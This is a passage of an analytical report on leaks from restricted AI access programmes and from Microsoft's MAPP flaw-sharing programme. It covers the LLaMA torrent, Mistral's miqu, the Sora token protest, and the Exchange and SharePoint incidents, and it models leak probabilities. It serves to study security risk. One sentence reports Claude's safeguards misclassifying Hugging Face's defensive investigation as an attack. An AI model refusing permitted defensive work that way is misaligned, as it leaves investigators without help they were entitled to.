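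| Apparent motive | Openness, perhaps | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Protest |
| Developer's response | Closed a download link, sent copyright notices | Asked for credit | Switched off all testers' access |

### LLaMA is public within a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that few researchers could study large language models because training and running them took so much computing power. Meta therefore offered the weights under a licence that barred commercial use. It would decide case by case on applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories.

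Applicants gave an email address, and Meta vetted each person before allowing the download, according to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald. Meta does not seem to have published how many people it approved. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked for that number in a letter that June (US Senate, 2023). In July, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 access requests, but many may have arrived after the leak, and Meta may not have approved them all.

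The leak came through 4chan, an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that a user called llamanon posted the smallest and largest models on the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* gave the date as 3 March. Llamanon shared the files as a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central computer. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had the official version, compared it with the leaked files and told The Verge that they matched.

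Soon afterwards, someone proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. The proposal included a link to Meta's application form.

Llamanon had made a mistake that sped up the leak. The torrent contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes as shawwn (2023), found it while waiting for the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. The link still worked, so Presser downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta's servers and was experimenting with it about half an hour later. Presser then made the link public.

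Meta closed it within two hours. Presser already had the files, and 90 minutes later had put a copy on a commercial storage service with free downloads. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views within days.

In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak and acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but defended the release strategy. The company also began asking websites to remove copies. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's download script, and GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories that had copied the script. Removing them made LLaMA slightly harder to find, but it did not affect files people had already downloaded, and Meta could not stop the torrent with a notice because torrents have no central host.

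Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all". The public still had little access, but any malicious person who looked for the model could get it. Meserole was right that such a leak burdens people who follow the rules. Honest researchers still filled in Meta's form and obeyed its licence, and takedown notices mostly stopped people who cared about copyright.

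### How much harm the LLaMA leak did

Some experts expected the leak to lead to widespread fraud. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study exaggerated claims about AI, replied that people had been predicting malicious use of language models for some time, but that there seemed to be no documented cases.

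Three months later, the senators' letter described only one use of the leaked model, which was automating profiles and conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators also found that LLaMA would write a letter from a pretend son asking for money, a request ChatGPT refused. This showed that the model could help a fraudster, but the senators cited no case of anyone using it for fraud.

LLaMA was also hard to use at first. It had not been trained for conversation, and Presser thought that poor default settings had made it look much worse than it was. Its smallest version needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, but by the end of the first weekend users had compressed a version to run on a single gaming graphics card. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, pointed out that most people still lacked the hardware for the largest version.

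The mild outcome of the LLaMA leak in 2023 is weak evidence of what would happen if the weights of Mythos leaked. LLaMA wrote text about as well as models anyone could already rent, so its leak gave criminals mainly privacy and freedom from safeguards, whereas criminals with the weights of Mythos could produce working attacks.

### An early-access customer leaks Mistral's model

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that people noticed the model used the same instruction format as Mistral's models and guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means rounding its weights so that it takes up less memory and can run on cheaper machines.

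Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post dated 31 January, which TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He said the employee had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with "a few selected customers". Some thought Mistral itself had leaked the model as a publicity stunt, since it liked to release models without fanfare.

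Mensch did not say when the customer received the model. Its main training finished in late September 2023, on the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B, so the customer had it for at most about four months before the leak. Mensch wrote that the company had distributed the model "quite openly", which may be true, but he also had a reason to play down the leak.

Calling the leaked model old understated the loss, because Mistral could still have charged for it. The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users, the model equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which customers could use only through Mistral's service.

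Mistral made no public attempt to get the model back. Mensch apparently commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its story. By then another user had posted an unquantised version. A takedown notice would have achieved little at that stage, and Mistral's business depended partly on the goodwill of the developers who were downloading its work.

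### Artists open Sora to the public

OpenAI unveiled Sora in February 2024 and let invited artists use it on OpenAI's computers, without giving them the weights. The artists' open letter put their number at about 300, and OpenAI said "hundreds". Taking part was voluntary and unpaid. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that, according to OpenAI, testers only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details.

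On 26 November some of the testers put a simple web page on Hugging Face where anyone could type a description and get a video of up to ten seconds. The page sent each request to OpenAI with the testers' own authentication tokens, which identify an account, so the public could use Sora without having the model or a login.

In their protest letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues accused OpenAI of "art washing", meaning that it used artists to make Sora look good to the art world, and of getting testing and publicity from people it did not pay. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. Seventeen artists and groups eventually signed the letter by name, and other testers signed anonymously.

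TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked* reported that the page had stopped working by 12:01 pm Eastern time. The artists said OpenAI had ended access after three hours. Visitors had made 217 videos by then, according to Elwes's *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024).

OpenAI paused access for all the artists, including those who had kept to the rules. Cancelling the tokens on the page would presumably have shut it down, but OpenAI may not have known how many other testers were willing to lend theirs. In a programme like Glasswing, the same response would take a security tool away from hospitals and banks during their repairs.

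People had already shared Sora's videos by the time OpenAI switched it off, and a developer who studied the page's code found signs of a faster "turbo" version that OpenAI had not announced. These disclosures did not matter for long, because OpenAI released Sora to paying customers on 9 December, 13 days after the leak. It had to pause new sign-ups because of the demand, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people*.

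### Why a quick response worked only for Sora

Meta and OpenAI reacted at about the same speed. Meta closed the exposed link within two hours of Presser's announcement, and OpenAI closed Sora after three hours. OpenAI's action ended public access to the model, while Meta's only removed one way of downloading a model that other people already had. A faster response would have helped Meta only if it had come before the first download finished, and even that would probably have failed because the torrent was already circulating.

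Mistral gave only a few customers access and permanently lost control of its model, while OpenAI admitted about 300 artists and regained control the same day, so the number of people admitted can't explain the difference. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, called the loss of access much less devastating than a loss of the weights would have been.

These are only three cases, and they differ in other ways. The artists who leaked access to Sora publicised it, so OpenAI found out immediately, whereas the Discord group that got into Mythos Preview kept quiet and reportedly had access for two weeks.

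The senators asked Meta whether it had considered hosting LLaMA itself, or letting researchers run it in a restricted environment. This would have suited anyone who wanted to test the model's answers for bias or false statements. It would have been much less useful for retraining the model or examining its internal workings, and the senators conceded that having the full model allows research that closed systems make harder. Meta would also have had to pay for the computing. These are good reasons to give some researchers the weights, but they don't mean that every approved applicant had to receive them in the first week.

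### Enthusiasm, protest and openness

Only the Sora leakers explained why they did it. Llamanon is not known to have given a reason, although the joke about saving Meta bandwidth, if it came from the same person, suggests impatience with having to apply. Presser, who was never bound by Meta's terms and only spread a model that somebody else had leaked, thought LLaMA's benefits would outweigh its harms by at least ten to one and was delighted to help others get it.

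Mensch described the person behind the Mistral leak as enthusiastic, but that person has not spoken publicly. The description may be accurate, though it also spared Mistral from accusing a customer of theft and made the leak sound like a compliment to the model.

None of these people seems to have wanted money, which weakens some of the usual deterrents. A developer can threaten to expel anyone who shares access, but Elwes wrote that the Sora protesters knowingly gave up their access and any future work with OpenAI. Many signed their names. Llamanon risked exposure too, since Meta could presumably match the link in the torrent to the person it had approved. Identifying marks such as this link and Mistral's watermark help trace a leak.

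Employees at Glasswing's partners have more to lose than the artists did, because they could be fired or sued. But they might have a similar motive: an engineer who believes that small hospitals are in danger without Mythos could see lending a login as a public service. Widening authorised access reduces that temptation, and so does giving people who disagree with the rules a way to complain. OpenAI could have met several of the artists' demands, such as paying them, without making Sora less secure.

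Enthusiasts and protesters want an audience, unlike spies and thieves, so the three cases probably make leakers look more idealistic than they are.

### What Meta and Mistral released afterwards

Biderman worried that the LLaMA leak would damage trust and make companies less willing to share their models with researchers. Meta, however, said after the leak that it would keep its open research practices (Fortune, 2023). In May its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, predicted that "the platform that will win will be the open one", in an interview quoted by VentureBeat. In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and made them free for research and most commercial use. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

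Meta had favoured open research for years before the leak, so the leak was probably not the main reason for this change. It probably made an open release easier to approve, because it showed Meta how many people wanted to build on LLaMA and that its immediate consequences were bearable.

Meta kept publishing weights up to at least Llama 4 in April 2025, the latest version listed in Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*. A report collected in gentic.news' *model leak* suggested that Meta would keep the weights of its newer Spark model private, though the report relied on a leak. Either policy avoids the weakness of the 2023 arrangement, in which Meta gave strangers a file and trusted them not to copy it.

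Mistral did not retreat either. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* that Mensch was presenting openness as a way to compete with richer rivals. The investment research firm Contrary Research says the company also builds its models so that businesses can run them on their own machines. Customers using models with public weights have only their own modifications to leak, but when Mistral gives customers weights that are not public, it still risks a leak like the one in 2024.

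### Weights in outsiders' hands up to December 2026

Giving confidential weights to selected partners has not become common among developers of the most capable models. Glasswing, Daybreak and Fairwind all give partners hosted access, so cloud companies are the main outsiders who could copy the weights.

Other developers publish their weights openly. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* described Kimi K3, which its developer, Moonshot, says beats some of the best closed models at certain tasks. Defenders sometimes need open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used them for part of its investigation because Claude's safeguards had misclassified the work as an attack. The demand that led Meta to share LLaMA remains, but published models now meet much of it.

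Since these programmes began, no frontier developer is publicly known to have lost the complete weights of a model it meant to keep private. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records other kinds of losses at Anthropic in early 2026, including the copying of Claude's abilities through large numbers of accounts and the accidental release of Claude Code's source code. The absence of known weight losses is only moderately reassuring, because a state that stole weights would use them in private.

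The closest recent case involved Fireworks AI, an American startup that runs models for others. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. It began telling customers the next day and said at first that it had found no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. On 24 October attackers got into one of its development machines by exploiting a security incident that had occurred the day before at one of its cloud suppliers. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), Fireworks had confirmed by 10 November that intruders had reached some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

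An incomplete set of weights may be useless, or a skilled thief may be able to replace the missing part. Fireworks did not disclose enough to tell which is true here. The report linked the attack to gangs that steal access to AI models and resell it. If so, the intruders wanted computing they could sell, and reached the weights in the process.

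## Microsoft's programme for sharing flaws early, 2008 to 2026

By December 2026 the restricted programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all run for less than a year, too short a time to learn how well their partners keep secrets in the long run. Microsoft has dealt with a similar problem since 2008, when its Active Protections Program (MAPP) began giving security firms confidential details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the company released the fixes. Microsoft has publicly confirmed one leak, in 2012, and investigated suspected leaks after hackers attacked its Exchange email software in 2021 and its SharePoint document software in 2025.

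### What the partners receive

Microsoft releases most of its fixes on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of each month. According to Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed MAPP, by 2008 attackers had tools that let them work out a flaw from its fix very quickly. Antivirus companies had to do the same analysis before they could block attacks, and many of their customers delayed installing fixes until they had tested them. Microsoft announced MAPP in August 2008 and planned to start it that October (Prince, 2008, *Microsoft Prepares Patch Tuesday Program for Security Vendors*).

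Partners receive a technical description of each flaw and instructions for recognising attacks on it. They may also get a proof of concept, a file that triggers the flaw without doing anything malicious, so that they can test their filters. An attacker who obtained that file would have much less work to do. Partners pay nothing, but they must not release their filters before Microsoft releases the fix.

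To join, a firm must sign a non-disclosure agreement and sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers. Under Microsoft's current published rules, it must also write its own filters, show that it can protect Microsoft's data and make no tools for attacking networks. The firm must report back 10 and 30 days after each release, which makes it easier to spot firms that collect the information without using it.

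| Tier | Notice before the fix | Who it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | 6 hours | Firms that the law obliges to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with no such obligation |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners that share data on attacks |
| Validate | Not published, probably up to 2 weeks | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

The programme's rules are inconsistent about whether a newcomer with no reporting obligation starts in Entry or Entry+. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reported that a small group of vetted companies could hear about flaws two weeks early.

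MAPP has grown slowly. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Weighs Fixes to Code-Sharing Plan After Suspected Leak* (2021) reported that it had 81 participants, and Microsoft has said it has more than 100. That is about half as many as Glasswing had in June 2026.

### How far the comparison goes

Like Glasswing, MAPP shares details of unfixed flaws with dozens of vetted companies in many countries, under signed agreements, and relies on those companies to control their own staff. It has done this more than 200 times, once for each monthly release.

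But MAPP partners get information and no model, so their record is a better guide to leaks of Glasswing's findings than to shared logins.

MAPP partners also have to keep secrets for a much shorter time than Glasswing partners. Microsoft has usually finished the fix before it tells MAPP partners about a flaw, and they have to keep quiet for two weeks at most. A Glasswing partner may have to keep a flaw secret for months while an overworked maintainer repairs it. However, Microsoft sends the same details to many firms, any of which could leak them, whereas a Glasswing partner mostly knows about the flaws it found itself.

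MAPP also differs in admitting Chinese security firms, which Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude. Suspicion of leaking has fallen mainly on those firms. If the suspicions are right, MAPP's history overstates the risk for a programme without such members.

### The leak of 2012

In May 2011 the Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. He sold it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's maker. Microsoft learned of it that August, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2012), and released a fix on 13 March 2012.

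MAPP partners had received the details about 24 hours earlier. According to a Threatpost article archived by Vulners, a program exploiting the flaw appeared on a Chinese download site on the day of the fix. Auriemma recognised a network packet in the program that he had modified by hand, so its author must have had material from his original report.

No one could tell from the packet alone who had leaked it. The Zero Day Initiative, which had also held the packet, was suspected first, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure*, but it denied any leak. Auriemma pointed out that Microsoft itself had written the program in November 2011, three months after hearing of the flaw. Other researchers found details in the program that only MAPP members were supposed to have. These clues suggested that the leak came from Microsoft or one of its partners.

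Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) that the code appeared to match what it had sent partners. Within two months, it announced in *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security firm, had breached its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the programme. Microsoft also said it had strengthened its controls, but it did not explain what the new controls were, how it had identified DPTech or whether anyone there had acted deliberately.

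The leak did limited damage because the program could crash a computer but not take control of it, and a fix was already available. But once the code was public, Auriemma saw no reason to withhold the full original report. He published it on 16 March, which gave attackers more information.

In July 2013 Microsoft lengthened the usual notice from 24 hours to three business days, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013), so that partners had more time to prepare and test their filters. It evidently thought that better protection on the day of a release was worth the extra risk of leaks.

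### Exchange in 2021

The evidence about the Exchange attacks is more mixed, because hackers were using the flaws before Microsoft told any partner. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) traced the attacks to 3 January. The security firm DEVCORE reported two of the flaws to Microsoft on 5 January, and Microsoft later planned to release fixes on 9 March.

On 23 February Microsoft sent proof-of-concept code to some MAPP partners. Three or four days later, attackers who had been picking specific targets began scanning the whole internet and installing backdoors (hidden ways back in) on any vulnerable server they found. Microsoft brought the fixes forward to 2 March. KrebsOnSecurity reported that by 5 March at least 30,000 American organisations and hundreds of thousands worldwide had backdoors on their systems.

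Investigators noticed that some tools from the later wave resembled the code Microsoft had sent out, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code*. The code went out exactly two weeks before the planned fix, so the recipients were probably the small group that got the longest notice. Microsoft did not say whether that group included any Chinese firms. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) later reported that the company had suspected at least two Chinese partners.

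A MAPP leak cannot explain how the attacks began, because they started seven weeks before partners had the code. At most, it explains the surge in late February. Nick Weaver, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, offered another explanation for the surge, that the hackers knew or guessed their methods would soon stop working. They would then have had good reason to break into as many servers as they could before the flaws were patched.

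Weaver's explanation accounts for the timing but not the similar code. That similarity is the best evidence of a leak, but it does not show whether any leak came from DEVCORE, Microsoft or a partner. DEVCORE had shared its working attack with Microsoft, which was investigating how the same attack came to be used before the fix.

Microsoft considered changing how and when it shared details with some partners, but it does not appear to have published any findings. It also kept admitting Chinese firms. The Wall Street Journal reported that the programme had 10 in 2021, and The Wire China counted at least 19 in 2025. The two may have counted differently, but the number was clearly not falling.

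### SharePoint in 2025

The suspicion in 2025 rested mostly on dates. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, Microsoft notified MAPP partners of the SharePoint flaws 14 days, 5 days and 1 day before the fix. These intervals match the notice periods of the different tiers.

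| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 May | A researcher breaks into SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin |
| 24 June | Microsoft notifies the first MAPP partners |
| 3 July | More partners hear |
| 7 July | The last notice goes out; hackers make the earliest attacks Microsoft later found |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a fix that proves incomplete |
| 14 July | The security firm Code White announces that it has reproduced the contest attack |
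| 20 July | Microsoft releases an emergency update |

The attacks affected customers who ran SharePoint on their own servers. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) confirmed that the company's hosted version did not have the flaws. Hackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, which oversees the agency, said the effect there was minimal and that it knew of no loss of classified information.

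Microsoft blamed two groups linked to the Chinese state, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third group based in China that also deployed ransomware. Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the notices to build the attack. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the Berlin contest, had also known about the flaws, so Childs had some reason to look for the leak elsewhere.

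### Other explanations for the SharePoint attacks

The contest had alerted hackers to a weakness in SharePoint 52 days before the first known attack. The Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa won $100,000 there by combining a login bypass with a second flaw. Briefly's *Blame a leak for Microsoft SharePoint attacks* explains that contestants describe their methods to the vendor in a private room. So the audience learned that an attack existed but not how to carry it out.

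Skilled hackers could have worked out the rest. Code White reproduced the attack with a single request to the server. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770* (2025) adds that another researcher, Soroush Dalili, identified the login flaw with help from Google's Gemini. These cases show that the flaws were not especially hard to rediscover, but Code White announced its success six days after Microsoft's fix and may have learned from it, whereas the hackers of 7 July had no fix to study.

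It would also be a remarkable coincidence if three groups had independently found the same attack at about the same time, but one group could have found it and passed it on to the others.

The dates are weaker evidence of a leak than they look. If hackers had found the flaws by themselves and were equally likely to strike on any day between the contest and the fix, there would be about a one in four chance that their first attack came after the first notice to partners. The chance would be higher if they had needed a few weeks to work out the method, or if they had expected the July fixes and wanted to strike first.

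The incomplete fix explains much of the damage but not how the attacks started, because they had begun by 7 July, the day before Microsoft released it. KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reported that hackers were exploiting flaws that the update of 8 July had only partly repaired. Even customers who had installed that update promptly were at risk until the emergency update. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) placed the mass break-ins in late July. Even if there was a leak, it would therefore be wrong to blame it for all 400 breaches.

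Childs drew a different conclusion from the incomplete fix. He found it suspicious that the hackers had an attack that could get past the fix the day before its release on 8 July. This would be strong evidence of inside knowledge if they used that version on 7 July, but the public accounts don't establish that they did. They may have started with the original attack and changed it after 8 July.

Any inside knowledge could also have come from outside MAPP. ProPublica found that a team of Microsoft engineers in China maintained SharePoint, including the version the hackers attacked. Engineers who repair the software could see the fix itself, whereas MAPP partners mainly receive advice on detecting attacks. ProPublica could not tell whether the team had any role in the attack, and Microsoft said an engineer in the United States supervised the team.

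Microsoft has never publicly confirmed a leak in 2025. Its spokesperson David Cuddy declined to discuss the findings of its review and mentioned "multiple working theories on the cause". *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, argued that Microsoft's later restrictions on Chinese firms appeared to confirm that MAPP information was reaching Chinese hackers. That goes too far, because a company may close a possible route without knowing whether anyone used it. A leak through MAPP is plausible and perhaps the most likely single explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than in 2012, when investigators had the leaked code and Microsoft named the firm responsible.

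### When the law requires a partner to tell

A non-disclosure agreement may not keep a flaw secret if the partner's government can demand the details. Since 2021 a Chinese regulation has required companies and researchers to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to help with the country's intelligence work. A partner that refused could get into trouble with its government, but one that broke its agreement with Microsoft might only be removed from MAPP.

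The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can see what companies report under the 2021 rule, according to research by Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne. The ministry also runs a national database of flaws. The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 Chinese MAPP partners were official supporters of that database. Ten of them belonged to its top tier, whose members must submit at least 20 flaws a year, including at least three critical ones.

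None of this proves that a partner handed over Microsoft's secrets. A firm can meet its quota with flaws it finds itself. It is also debatable whether a firm has "discovered" a flaw that Microsoft told it about. But a cautious company might report the flaw anyway, and the employee who did so could sincerely believe they were obeying the law.

The 48-hour limit matters more for the tiers that hear earlier. A firm told on 24 June or 3 July would have reached the deadline before the attacks of 7 July, while a firm told on 7 July would have reached it after the fix was public. Giving 24 hours' notice therefore avoids a direct conflict with the 2021 rule, as long as the firm waits until the deadline to report and officials do not ask sooner.

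One reason to keep Chinese firms in the programme is that they protect Microsoft's customers in China, who would otherwise be easier to attack. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, thought their membership also gave the United States more insight into what China could do, although he criticised the lack of oversight. Microsoft had already removed Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020 because of American export controls, not because it had found a leak.

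### Written descriptions instead of exploit code

Microsoft changed the rules in July 2025 without expelling the Chinese partners. Firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer get proof-of-concept code. They would instead receive a general written description at the same time as the fix, Claims Journal reported. Microsoft also disclosed that the centres in China where officials could inspect its source code had received no visitors since 2019 and that it had closed them.

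A general description of a flaw is much less useful to an attacker than a test file that triggers it. If the description arrives with the fix, leaking it gives hackers hardly any head start, since they can study the fix themselves. But this leaves the firms' customers less protected, because without advance notice their filters will often be late, and without the test file the filters may miss some attacks.

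By April 2026 Microsoft had relaxed the timing slightly and moved to the present four tiers. Firms with a legal duty to report flaws now receive general information six hours before the fix, but they still receive no proof-of-concept code and cannot join any higher tier. Under the earlier rules, every new partner received 24 hours' notice. Applicants must also now declare any obligation to report flaws to others, which the earlier rules did not require.

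The new restriction depends on which laws apply to a firm, so Microsoft does not need to prove that the firm has leaked anything. It is more predictable than the unwritten test under which SK Telecom lost its access to Mythos, because a firm can read the rule and know which tier it will be in. But it relies partly on applicants' honesty, and it does not cover a firm that passes on secrets voluntarily or an employee who sells them.

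Microsoft's published list of programme partners still included the Chinese firms Alibaba, Baidu, Antiy and ThreatBook in June 2026. Antiy and ThreatBook also support the database of China's state security ministry.

AI has made withholding the code less useful. In November 2026 Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* warned that an attacker could now turn a flaw into a working attack within hours. A clear written description might be enough to do this, so the six hours' notice that Chinese firms get may help an attacker more than it would have in 2025. Defenders also need early notice more than before. By Microsoft's figures, 38% of critical exposures from Patch Tuesday flaws stay unpatched for more than five days, and during that time customers depend on the filters that MAPP partners write.

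## How often confidentiality fails in large programmes

David Lindner, the security chief who guessed that thousands of people already had access to Mythos Preview, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" and that it became more likely as Anthropic added companies.

A leak becomes more likely as more people have access. Whether one was bound to happen depends on how often each person leaks, and Lindner gave no figure for that. The Discord group's access doesn't help estimate that rate either, because it came through a contractor rather than a partner. The best available estimates come from other groups entrusted with secrets, such as American officials with security clearances and the firms in Microsoft's programme.

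### From one person's leak rate to a whole programme

Suppose each person leaks at a rate of p per year, so that p = 0.001 means one leak a year for every thousand people. Over a very short period h, one person leaks with probability ph and keeps quiet with probability 1 − ph. A longer period t contains t/h of these short ones, so the person keeps quiet throughout with probability (1 − ph)^(t/h). As h shrinks, this approaches exp(−pt), where exp(x) means e to the power x and e is about 2.718. If n people act independently, they all keep quiet with probability exp(−npt). The chance of at least one leak by time t is therefore

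1 − exp(−npt).

The product npt is the expected number of leaks. Setting the formula equal to one half gives a median time to the first leak of 0.69/(np) years.

If each organisation has 40 users, 50 organisations have 2,000 users and 200 have 8,000. The figure of 40 is invented, but it lies between Anthropic's current limit of 25 for its highest tier and the 50 or more that Lindner's guess implies.

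| Yearly leak rate per person | Chance of a leak within a year, 50 organisations | Chance of a leak within a year, 200 organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% |

At 1 in 10,000, quadrupling the programme only roughly triples the chance of a leak, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. At 1 in 1,000, a leak within the year is likely at either size, so the time to the first leak is a more useful measure. Quadrupling the programme cuts the median time from about four months to about one. A leak after one month would come early in the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected its head start to last.

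The number of Glasswing partners changed over time, so npt becomes p multiplied by the total person-years of access. With 50 organisations for the eight weeks from 7 April to 2 June and 200 for the rest of the first year, the example comes to about 7,100 person-years. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak in the first year is 51%.

The formula also shows how high p would have to be for Lindner to be right. If "bound to happen" means a 95% chance of a leak within a year among 2,000 users, about 1 person in 670 would have to leak each year. For a 95% chance within the two weeks before Bloomberg's story, the annual rate would have to be 1 in 26.

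The chance of at least one leak is a good measure of the danger from leaked weights, but a worse one for leaked logins, because the developer can cancel them. Suppose every leaked login works for two weeks, about as long as the Discord group reportedly had access. With 8,000 users and a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, some outsider would have access about 3% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, this rises to about 26%. A developer that expects one leak therefore still has a reason to prevent more.

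### Counting organisations instead of people

Some failures have little to do with how many employees have logins. A company may be just as likely to publish an API key by accident or set up its login system badly with 5 users as with 50. It is simpler to model these failures by giving each organisation a yearly probability q of leaking. If k organisations leak independently, the chance that at least one leaks within a year is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

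If each organisation independently has a q = 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 64% with 50 organisations and 98% with 200. A large programme is therefore likely to leak even if each partner rarely does.

With 40 users per organisation, a q of 2% corresponds to a personal rate of about 1 in 2,000, and a personal rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a q of 0.4%.

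### Three conspiracies that came out

The best-known attempt to estimate p comes from the study of conspiracy theories. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) examines how long a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer could stay secret. Grimes took three real secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. He then estimated the leak rate per person from the number of people involved and the number of years each secret had lasted.

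| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, because it most favours the conspiracy theories. At that rate, at most about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure.

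*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes had put a changing number of conspirators into an equation for a constant one. As a result, some of his curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equation about a month later. The main results still held because Grimes had calculated them for constant numbers. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extended the model to a growing group, which would suit a programme like Glasswing better, but kept essentially the same leak rate.

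Another oddity of Grimes's formula is that it uses 1 − (1 − p)^n, the probability of at least one leak a year, where the formula above uses np, the expected number. Because a probability can't exceed 1, his yearly version never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know the secret. The result also depends on the unit of time. In 2021 he worked in weeks and found that a conspiracy of about 887,000 drug-company employees would reach even odds of exposure after 11 weeks. His yearly version gives about 37 weeks for the same people. The difference is negligible for a few thousand people with p at 4 in a million, so it hardly matters for Glasswing.

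The data are a bigger problem than the mathematics. Martin Robbins, another commenter, objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when the rate in one was more than 50 times the rate in either of the others. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest and discussed the uncertainty.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, added that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the ones that never did. Selecting only exposed secrets makes people look more likely to leak than they are. Hagen also objected that Grimes had counted everyone at an agency, including the many employees who knew nothing about the secret, which makes the leak rate look too low. If only 1,000 of the National Security Agency's 30,000 staff had known about PRISM, the rate would rise from 4 to about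 120 in a million. Grimes knew about both problems and thought that his generous headcounts outweighed the selection. He may be right, but nobody knows how large the correction should be.

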